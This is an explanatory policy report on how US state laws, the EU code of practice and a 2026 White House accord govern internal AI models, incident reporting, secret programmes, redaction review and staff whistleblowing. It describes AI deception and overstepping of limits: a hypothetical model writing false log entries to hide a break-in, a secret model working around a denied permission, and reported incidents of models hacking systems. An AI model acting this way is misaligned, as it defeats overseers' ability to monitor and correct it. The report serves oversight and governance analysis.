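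Illinois and California are roughly equal on staff reporting, with California perhaps slightly ahead. Both states' statutes provide for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine cites these features as evidence that Illinois has stronger staff protections. California also makes a company prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed an employee anyway, a provision missing from the equivalent section in Illinois.

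### Risk ownership under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign is still bound by the act and must show compliance in some other way.

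The safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk, its term for the most severe risks, into four roles:

| Role | Duty | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the activity that creates it, such as the head of research or head of product |
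| Support and monitoring | Help with risk assessments and check the process | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This resembles the three lines model, with the board added. The code also makes the head of research responsible for the risk of the research, whereas the American laws do not specify who is responsible. Safety staff can advise and check, but a research leader cannot leave the danger of an experimental model to them.

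The third role is awkward for the American companies. OpenAI's Mia Glaese and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan each combine research and safety duties, so neither would fit the code's description of the monitoring role. Either company could designate someone else, such as a chief compliance officer, but that person would need enough staff and information to monitor effectively.

The table is a safe harbour, so a signatory that follows it, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the commitment on responsibilities. A company may organise itself differently if it still assigns all four responsibilities clearly. Separating research from monitoring is therefore strongly expected but not required, and a company that doesn't separate them should expect the EU's AI Office to ask why.

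### When the AI Act reaches an internal model

The code applies only to models within the scope of the AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that most models used only by employees are still within scope. The act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Giving a model tools and access to company infrastructure probably amounts to building such a system.

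Two research exemptions cut the other way:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service.

Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly. On their account, the first is meant for systems such as models built to study deception in a laboratory, so a model that speeds up the development of commercial products should not qualify. They read the second as ending when the company starts using the system for practical work.

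This reading is plausible, but an exception in the same recital weakens it. Under this exception, the obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. Whether an internal coding agent is "essential" to the next public model is a matter of degree. It is hard to call Claude inessential when it writes most of Anthropic's internal code, but an agent that only sorts experimental results might qualify for the exception. No court appears to have settled the point.

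An American company that lets only its Californian staff use a model can fairly argue that it has not put the model into service in the EU. But if it later sells the model there, the code's duty to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle" also covers the earlier period.

Regulators would still learn much less about a model that never goes on sale. Kwon and Casper explain that when a company places a model on the market, the code requires a detailed Model Report with test results and a description of the model's abilities. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's Model 2 could be one such model.

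Under the code, a signatory must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and is much broader than anything in the American definitions. The Hugging Face break-in would have fitted it fairly easily if the model was in scope.

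### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Official statements in December list xAI under SpaceX.

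Besides the internal team and the board committee, the companies promised controls on their models and an outside auditor or evaluator. The controls apply "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They therefore cover an experimental model earlier than the state laws' duty to review safeguards, which begins only with release or extensive internal use. The accord also asks companies to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, regardless of how much damage results.

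On 3 December 2026 the White House announced the first dates, which CNA reported:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a process for putting controls on model alignment in place.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. Its independent board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

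Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards they might use to judge a company. They may end up helping to write those standards, which would be useful but would also mean judging companies against their own advice. Business Standard points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors to do quite different jobs.

The accord does not require a named executive or a report to the government, and it sets no deadline for telling the board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

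A voluntary promise can have legal effects. A company that falsely announces it has an independent auditor could face a claim under consumer protection law. California is already using that law against OpenAI over the company's public statements about testing. State attorneys general will have more statements to check after the announcements due at the end of December.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reach over internal use | Who must hear, and when | Named person |
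|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework, quarterly summaries and incidents | State emergency office, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is at risk | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same, for models with a link to New York | Financial services department, 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Three contacts for inquiries |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | The same, plus audits | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Three contacts; auditors assess senior personnel |
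| EU code of practice | In effect for signatories | Partial and disputed | AI Office, 2 to 15 days depending on harm | Four roles, with research kept apart from monitoring |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Training and deployment | Board committee, no deadline | None |

### Deadlines after an invented incident

Suppose the company in the earlier examples has given its model Heron to all 600 employees, including some in New York, Illinois and Ireland. The company is a large developer and has signed the EU code.

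At 18:00 on Friday 5 March 2027, a monitor flags a mismatch between Heron's activity log and the network records. At 20:00 an on-call engineer confirms that Heron has been writing false log entries to hide a break-in at one of the company's suppliers. Nobody was testing Heron for deception. The company's lawyers later decide that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident.

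| Deadline | What is due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 March, 20:00 | Notice to a suitable authority, if anyone faces imminent death or serious injury | All three states |
| Monday 8 March, 20:00 | Incident reports to New York's financial services department, and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Wednesday 10 March | Initial report to the AI Office on a serious cybersecurity breach | EU code |
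| Saturday 20 March | Incident report to the Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
| 31 March, if the company reports by calendar quarter | Summary of any new assessment of internal-use risk | All three states |
| No fixed date | Report to the board committee | White House Accord |

The table starts the clock at 20:00 on Friday because an employee knew the important facts by then. The state laws do not specify whose knowledge counts, but courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. A cautious lawyer would count from the engineer's discovery, even if the head of research heard about it a day later.

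The 24-hour rule determines how quickly the head of research has to act. Someone must find out what the supplier's server controls, which might be office printers or hospital pumps. If that takes four hours, the executives' decision takes two, and reaching the right authority takes another two, research must send the warning by noon on Saturday, eight hours before the deadline. Under the 72-hour rule, if investigation, legal advice and drafting take 48 hours, the warning could wait until 20:00 on Saturday.

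These are the latest possible times, and they assume that people answer their phones at the weekend. Nobody knows on Friday night which deadline applies, so the head of research should call the chief executive, the head of security and the general counsel within about an hour. If the head of research waits for a staff meeting at 09:00 on Monday, 61 of the 72 hours will have passed, and the 24-hour deadline, if it applied, will have expired on Saturday.

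OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this is a real danger. Eight days after the June alert about its agents' message board, the finding had still not reached the leaders who needed it. A delay that long would miss the deadlines in New York and Illinois and the EU's five-day deadline, but would leave a week to meet California's. For a Delaware company, a missed filing could also be evidence that an officer had ignored a red flag.

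After the initial report, the EU code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The states allow amended reports, so a company can file what it knows and correct the details later, which makes it hard to justify waiting for a complete investigation.

### The gaps of January 2026 and what later law changed

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the European rules, the California and New York laws, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Illinois's statute and the White House Accord came later, so they are a fair test of whether lawmakers have responded.

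California and New York require companies to review safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the output. Heron's pilot with 40 volunteers was probably not extensive, and its use by 600 people probably was. But a company could argue that one agent with permission to change training code matters more than 600 chat users. Illinois copied the wording and doesn't define it either.

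Assessments of internal models can go out of date because the law requires checks only at intervals. Between checks, a company applies its own criteria for which changes to disclose, and Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes could add up without any one of them meeting those criteria. The EU code is better on paper because it requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, for instance through new tools, but the provider decides what is material. Illinois kept the quarterly summaries and added an annual audit, which is even less frequent. The accord's continuous internal controls come closest to solving this problem, if companies carry them out.

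Officials usually learn about a company's internal models only from the company. The proposed federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registration rule, which Illinois adopted, partly solves this problem, but neither state's register lists the models a company uses internally. The quarterly summaries also omit the underlying test results, so officials have to trust the company's description.

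Illinois has made the most progress on this third gap. From 2028, an outside auditor will be able to compare the summaries with the evidence behind them and publish a report on the controls. No state will require an audit in 2027, and a year is a long time when companies replace their best internal models every few months. The accord's auditors may fill part of the gap, but they are not required to publish their findings.

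Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could base obligations on what a system does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure or doing work the company relies on. This would fit internal deployment much better than "extensive" use, but they note that companies would be describing their own systems. A threshold for the computing power a model uses inside the company would be easier to verify, but it would correspond less closely to danger. A heavily used chat assistant could exceed it while a rarely used agent with dangerous permissions stayed below it.

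They also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. None of the three states has adopted this proposal, which would change the head of research's position more than any of the others. At present, the company pays the fine if a summary to the state leaves out a known failure. Because the liability would cover only knowing misstatements, it would not punish a research leader for an honest mistake or a bad prediction. It could still make some executives prefer not to know about failures, so it would work best alongside a duty to assess internal models on a fixed schedule.

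## Oversight when only a few people may know about a programme

The reporting duties described so far assume that the people who should hear about an experimental model are allowed to know it exists. Sometimes they are not, because a company can limit a project to a few dozen employees, and the head of research probably has the most influence over who is included. The line of accountability can still remain intact if someone independent at each stage has full access.

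Anthropic has published the most detailed rules on the subject, but they cover reports about its models, not secret projects as such. Very little is public about who inside any AI company reviews classified government work.

### Why companies restrict knowledge

Companies probably restrict knowledge of a programme most often to protect trade secrets. An employee who understands a new training method can take it to a competitor without copying any files. Companies also fear the theft of model weights, because a thief can run the model without its safeguards. Some test results are dangerous in themselves, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A company may also do classified work for a government.

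A company decides who may see its own secrets, so it can give a safety reviewer access the same day. If the information is classified, a government decides who may see it. A clearance can take months, and disclosing the information to a director without one can be a crime.

Safety evidence often includes information that a company wants to keep secret. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on the good record of earlier models made in similar ways. A sceptical reader would want to know how similar, but Anthropic removed some of the text at that point to protect its intellectual property. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites a person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings, who said that this overlap between secrets and safety evidence can lead to arguments and redactions.

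### How need-to-know access removes reviewers

Under need-to-know access, people receive information only if their work requires it, whatever their rank. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for several levels of staff clearance, role-specific permissions, and barriers between sensitive assets, to limit the damage one attacker or disloyal employee could do. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

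Limiting who knows about a programme is a sensible precaution against spies, but the people who want to build the system usually write the access list. They think first of engineers, and reviewers do not seem to them to need any information until there is something to review.

Suppose the company in the earlier examples starts a secret successor to Heron, and the head of research admits 40 engineers to the project. The head of safety knows its code name but cannot see its test results. The project is exempt from monitoring because its logs would reveal the training method to the monitoring team. When the model works around a denied permission, the engineers tell the head of research, and no other executive knows. The chief executive hears about the project from the head of research. No one has broken a rule, but the people responsible for raising objections have not heard about the incident.

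Published rules might not cover such a project. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it has determined that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already covered. The requirement applies, at a minimum, to any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model used by a 40-person project might not qualify, and only people who know about the model can judge whether it poses such risks.

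Stix and colleagues raise a different worry, that a few people inside a company could use a highly advanced model to gather economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Secrecy would then shield the people who most need oversight. Restrictions inside a company can also help. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include internal barriers and monitoring that would stop even a chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff use very advanced AI.

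### Clearing reviewers in advance

The simplest remedy is to bring reviewers into the programme before the work starts. Stix and colleagues proposed tiered access, under which "cleared internal staff" would receive critical safety information about an internal model.

An access policy should list the posts that always have access, such as the head of safety and the head of monitoring, rather than let each project leader decide whom to invite. Each post also needs a deputy who can review the programme when the post holder is on holiday.

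Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Stress-Testing Team, which looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. For the pilot sabotage report that Bowman and colleagues published in October 2025, Anthropic gave all the text it had redacted to this team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR. It asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review published with the report. Anthropic followed much the same procedure for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

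Letting a team see the redacted text and comment on it is a good arrangement for a report on a model the public already knows about. But Anthropic's published procedures do not give the team the power to reverse a redaction or delay a model. Anthropic does not seem to have said whether the team joins secret projects from the start, or who its leader reports to.

The company's newest internal reviewer is one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French news report, the model reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 Risk Report in 24 minutes, with access to many of the company's Slack channels, confidential documents and source code. It identified no claims as knowingly false, but judged one passage more reassuring than the full facts supported.

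It also objected that the report left out the most informative incident, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Few companies would publish such a complaint, though readers still do not learn from it what the incident was. A model can search far more internal material than any employee has time to read, which makes it useful for finding omissions, but giving it access to the company's secrets also creates a risk.

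### The full report and the public one

A company can also write one complete report for insiders and publish a redacted copy. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives different readers different versions:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report, with the existence of each redaction disclosed and usually a brief reason |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
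| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| The board and the LTBT | The report, the decision by the chief executive and the RSO, and staff criticism |
| Outside reviewers, when there is a formal review | The sections they review, with only the redactions needed for legal reasons |

Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full report, as GovAI described in March. Anthropic explained that some facts were both important to its risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should know them, especially as the company grew. That reason is sound, but a critic would most want to see these facts. Anthropic relies on the 200 or more readers of the full report to raise concerns if the public version hides too much, yet its policy does not specify who chooses them. A list of only researchers would satisfy the rule. Reserving places for safety, security and legal staff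 would take almost no effort.

The policy is also somewhat unclear about what directors and trustees see. They receive the "underlying" report, which suggests a full copy, but the policy does not explicitly guarantee one. The trust's regular briefings must cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic has not committed to telling the trust about every restricted project. Such a commitment would be useful because trustees cannot ask about a model they do not know exists.

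### Who checks the redactions

Someone who has read the hidden text needs to check whether the company had a good reason to hide it. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) did this for all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought the fifth, labelled as protecting public safety, also protected the company's operational security. In all five cases, METR judged that publication would have disadvantaged Anthropic without doing much to help the public understand the risk.

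That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was not using redactions to hide bad news in that report. It is one report about one model, however, and the company does not have to get an outside check every time. Its policy requires a full external review only when two conditions hold:

- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** This means a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.
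- **The public version is "significantly redacted".** This means that the missing text is important enough that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The wording suggests that any one of them is enough. If so, the trust can act without persuading the executives who wrote the report. GovAI nevertheless called the conditions narrow and pointed out that Anthropic decides what to redact. The trust can request a review in other cases, but it did not do so for the August report.

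The first condition may already be met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. If the condition is met, the need for an outside review depends mainly on how much Anthropic removes.

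In a formal review, the outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses how much the company has hidden, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage matters to a disagreement about risk. The reviewer can warn readers, without revealing the argument, that a redaction conceals a weak one.

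Anthropic has kept more control in less formal reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their work, though it made no redactions.

### An executive outside the programme, and a lasting record

Someone senior needs access to every restricted project without running any of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has suitable duties, including approving relevant development decisions and checking major contracts against the Responsible Scaling Policy. But Jared Kaplan, who appears to hold the post, is also chief science officer, so he is not outside research. OpenAI's published framework does not assign this oversight role to anyone.

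The head of security might be a better choice at either company, because security staff usually administer the access lists and would know when a new one appeared. They could keep a register of restricted projects, give a reviewer access without the project leader's consent, and report to the chair of the board's safety committee. A director who is not allowed to know the details could still learn each quarter, for example, that the company has six restricted projects and that safety staff have access to only five.

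Keeping records allows someone to check later what the reviewers could not see at the time. California's SB 53 allows companies to redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not cover a project that never appears in a published document.

Once its models can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic intends to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the models themselves. These records are useful only if nobody on the project can switch off the record-keeping, even by accident, as happened with the logs of Anthropic's biological filters.

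### US special access programmes

Governments have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies have. A special access programme is a US classified programme with stricter limits on access than its level of secrecy would normally require. The Pentagon has used such programmes to develop stealth aircraft.

A 1987 law, now section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires the defence secretary to report every year on special access programmes to the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees of both houses of Congress. A new programme may not start until 30 days after those committees have been notified. The secretary may leave information out of a report if they decide that including it would harm national security, but must still give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

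The law specifies by office which legislators must be told, so the people running a programme cannot choose friendlier ones. An AI company could adopt a similar rule, under which nobody may start using a restricted model until the company has notified the chair of the board's safety committee. The chief executive could limit how many directors hear the details, but could not withhold them from every director.

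People who are entitled to reports on a secret programme may still receive inaccurate ones. The US Navy developed the A-12 stealth attack aircraft as a special access programme. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, gave Congress a reassuring account of it. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the agreed cost, and Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. A Navy inquiry found that programme managers had played down pessimistic cost analyses instead of passing them on. Optimism and pressure to keep the programme going were probably the main causes, but secrecy also meant that fewer independent analysts could challenge the figures.

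In October 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began a surveillance programme. The White House restricted knowledge of it as tightly as if it were a Pentagon special access programme. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had at first relied on a single lawyer in its Office of Legal Counsel to assess the programme's legality, without the usual review of his work. When other department lawyers gained access in 2003, they found serious faults in his analysis. The NSA's own inspector general did not gain access until August 2002.

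The few members of Congress who knew about the programme also provided little oversight. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney, by then vice-president, in July 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. If only one director is told about a secret model, that director would be in much the same position, so the company should give a technical adviser access too.

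Section 119 requires the Pentagon to tell some legislators about its most secret aircraft. Neither it nor any similar federal law covers a private company's most secret AI models, so Congress has to ask about them. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office about the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

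### Classified work at AI companies

Several AI companies do classified work, and OpenAI has said the most about who can review it. In January 2025 it announced that one of its reasoning models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for work that included nuclear security. It promised a careful review of the uses, with safety advice from OpenAI researchers who held security clearances. When it agreed in February 2026 to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it again said that cleared safety researchers would be involved.

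Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and would refuse less often when handling classified material. It did not identify any reviewers with security clearances.

Most classified work is external deployment, since the government is a customer, but it can still affect how a company judges its own models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, tests whether Claude could help someone build one. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the agency shares only high-level results and guidance. The head of research may therefore receive a conclusion about a model without the evidence for it. This may matter less under Anthropic's current policy, since the February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear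 risks from its main categories. GovAI noted that Anthropic gave no reason, and guessed that the company now thinks nuclear risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

Most of what an outsider would need to know is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have disclosed how many of their safety staff hold clearances, who could halt a classified project, or whether the SAG or the RSO must review one. Anthropic's RSO checks major contracts, but the company's policy does not require the RSO to hold a clearance. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board and the SSC in 2024 and might well have been able to get access, but a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular project. There is no public evidence that any AI company has built a secret internal model for a government, though such a project would presumably leave little trace.

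A company has the most leverage before it signs a classified contract, so it could refuse to sign unless the agency agrees to clear at least one safety reviewer from outside the project and one independent director.

### Whether secrecy protects safety or hides errors

Secrecy sometimes protects safety, because both outsiders and a company's future AI models could learn about weaknesses in its security from published plans. Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the full August report, to keep them out of search indexes and the data that trains future models. rud.is called this reasonable but regretted the loss of transparency.

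The surveillance programme is better evidence that secrecy hides errors than Anthropic's mistakes are, because the access rules had kept out the lawyers who eventually found the programme's faults. Anthropic's missing filters and the unintended internet access in its tests went unnoticed for months, but neither involved a secret project, so they show only that a company can overlook its own faults. The favourable view thezvi takes of the August report assumes that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which only someone who has read the full version can check.

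Strict rules may also discourage staff from talking to people who could help. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account.

A rough calculation suggests that a few reviewers add little to the risk of a leak. Suppose each person on a project has a 0.5% chance of leaking its secret each year. With 40 engineers, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Adding five reviewers raises it to about 20%. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 83%. Reviewers at the same company who read the same tests are not really independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the first few still help a great deal.

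On the same assumption, telling 200 people would raise the chance of a leak to about 63%. That is a good reason not to tell the whole company about a sensitive project, but a poor reason to exclude the head of safety.

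## Staff reports and outside assessors that bypass the head of research

A head of research who misjudges a warning, or has a reason to play it down, can keep it from the people above them. Companies can reduce this risk by giving staff a way to report to someone else and by letting outside evaluators examine the evidence directly. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, on rather different terms.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's staff reporting channel is fully independent of research. METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest any of the outside evaluators has. In November 2026, METR contradicted part of Anthropic's Risk Report. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower jobs and less contact with staff. They arrived about six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

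### Why one reporting line is not enough

When reports go up a single line, each person decides what the next one hears. The OpenAI responders who let a hacking test continue on 27 June 2026 seem to have made an honest mistake, while the executives who answered two employees' warning about weak monitoring by pointing to the release schedule had a conflict of interest. An employee whose warning gets no reply usually cannot tell which of these happened, so they should be able to use a second reporting route without having to prove or even suspect bad faith.

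Outsiders who can only ask executives have the same difficulty. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

A second reporting route needs a recipient who is outside the research chain of command and whose pay and promotion do not depend on the head of research. The recipient must be able to get test results and logs without asking the research department. Anyone who files a report needs protection from punishment and a reply by a fixed date, so that the company cannot end the matter by not responding. The head of research should still have a chance to answer the complaint but should not choose who judges it.

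### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic has a policy for staff who suspect a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company released the current version internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. According to Anthropic's changelog, the update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because a researcher who is unsure will often hesitate to file an accusation.

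AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed the version before this update. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and research partners and evaluation organisations also seemed able to use the channel. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

The RSO is an awkward recipient because Jared Kaplan, who appears to hold the post, is also the chief science officer. In version 2.2 of the RSP, in force until February 2026, the company promised a way to send reports about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. That works if an employee thinks Kaplan himself broke the policy, but less well if the complaint is about a research manager he oversees or a decision he supported as chief science officer. The company did not promise the same route for complaints about the chief executive. A simple alternative would be to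 send every report about a research decision to a director or the general counsel.

The quarterly update on staff reports includes complaints the company could not substantiate, which gives the board some protection against an RSO who dismisses too many of them. But under version 2.2, the RSO also updated the board on noncompliance. Directors could easily check the quarterly update by asking NAVEX how many reports it had received.

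Anthropic's log entry does not describe what someone who reports a concern learns about the outcome. California law requires that the staff it protects get monthly updates on concerns they raise anonymously.

The channel's scope may be a bigger limitation. AIWI noted that the earlier policy covered only breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Since February 2026 the RSP has relied more on the leadership's judgement, and a poor judgement is hard to report as a breach. An employee who thought that Model 2, Anthropic's most capable internal model in July, had received too much access too soon might have no breach to report.

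### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published on 12 January, divides reports into misconduct, which means breaking the law or company policy, and AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can take either to the Compliance team, which also runs an Integrity Line where it can exchange messages with people who report concerns without learning who they are. Compliance is a better first recipient than Anthropic's RSO because Compliance does not run research.

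The two kinds of report get quite different treatment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated time |
| Conflicts of interest | Checked before anyone takes the case | No stated check |
| Who examines it | An investigator | Compliance, with relevant experts |
| Where it can go | The manager responsible; the audit committee if serious | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
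| What the reporter learns | An update within 30 days, then the outcome as far as privacy allows | That the review has ended |

When someone reports a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may close the case if it finds that they are. OpenAI states that this review is not "a formal investigation". An employee who reports a dangerous model can therefore expect a less definite response than one who reports a colleague's false expenses.

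OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this arrangement. Safety disputes are often technical, and a compliance officer cannot judge whether a monitor has a blind spot or only a temporary drop in performance. Employees will also disagree with many decisions their colleagues made carefully, and the company should not investigate someone each time. But it makes Compliance dependent on experts, and since July many of OpenAI's safety experts have reported to a research executive.

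Suppose that in the Heron example the head of research tells the chief executive's delegate that the monitor caught 41 of 50 planted acts, but leaves out that five of the nine misses looked like routine file clean-up. The monitoring lead complains. Compliance asks an expert whether the delegate had enough information. The expert has read only the head of research's report, sees a small drop in the catch rate, and answers yes. The review would have worked if Compliance had collected the list of missed acts itself.

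The boundary between the tracks is also hard to apply. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An engineer who discovers that a team skipped a required test rarely knows whether the team did so intentionally. OpenAI could solve this by investigating every apparent breach until it has ruled out intent.

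If a misconduct report concerns someone in Compliance, an OpenAI employee can take it to the legal department, human resources or the security investigators instead. OpenAI names no such internal alternative for safety concerns. Staff can always report to outside authorities, including regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The policy lists only public bodies as authorities, so it does not clearly protect someone who takes a concern to a nonprofit such as METR. When it published the policy, OpenAI added that staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

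AIWI warns that internal policies like OpenAI's seldom create rights that an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most people complain inside their company before they go anywhere else, but it is still a good reason for staff not to rely on a company's promise alone.

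The break-in at Hugging Face began only two weeks after the alert of 27 June, so a 30-day process for replying to staff reports would have finished after the harm had begun. A reporting channel is better suited to slow problems, such as weak monitoring that several managers have accepted. Urgent problems still need someone who can stop the test.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Both had pushed for companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

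*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began to look for the source. Its security investigators suspected that secrets had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information.

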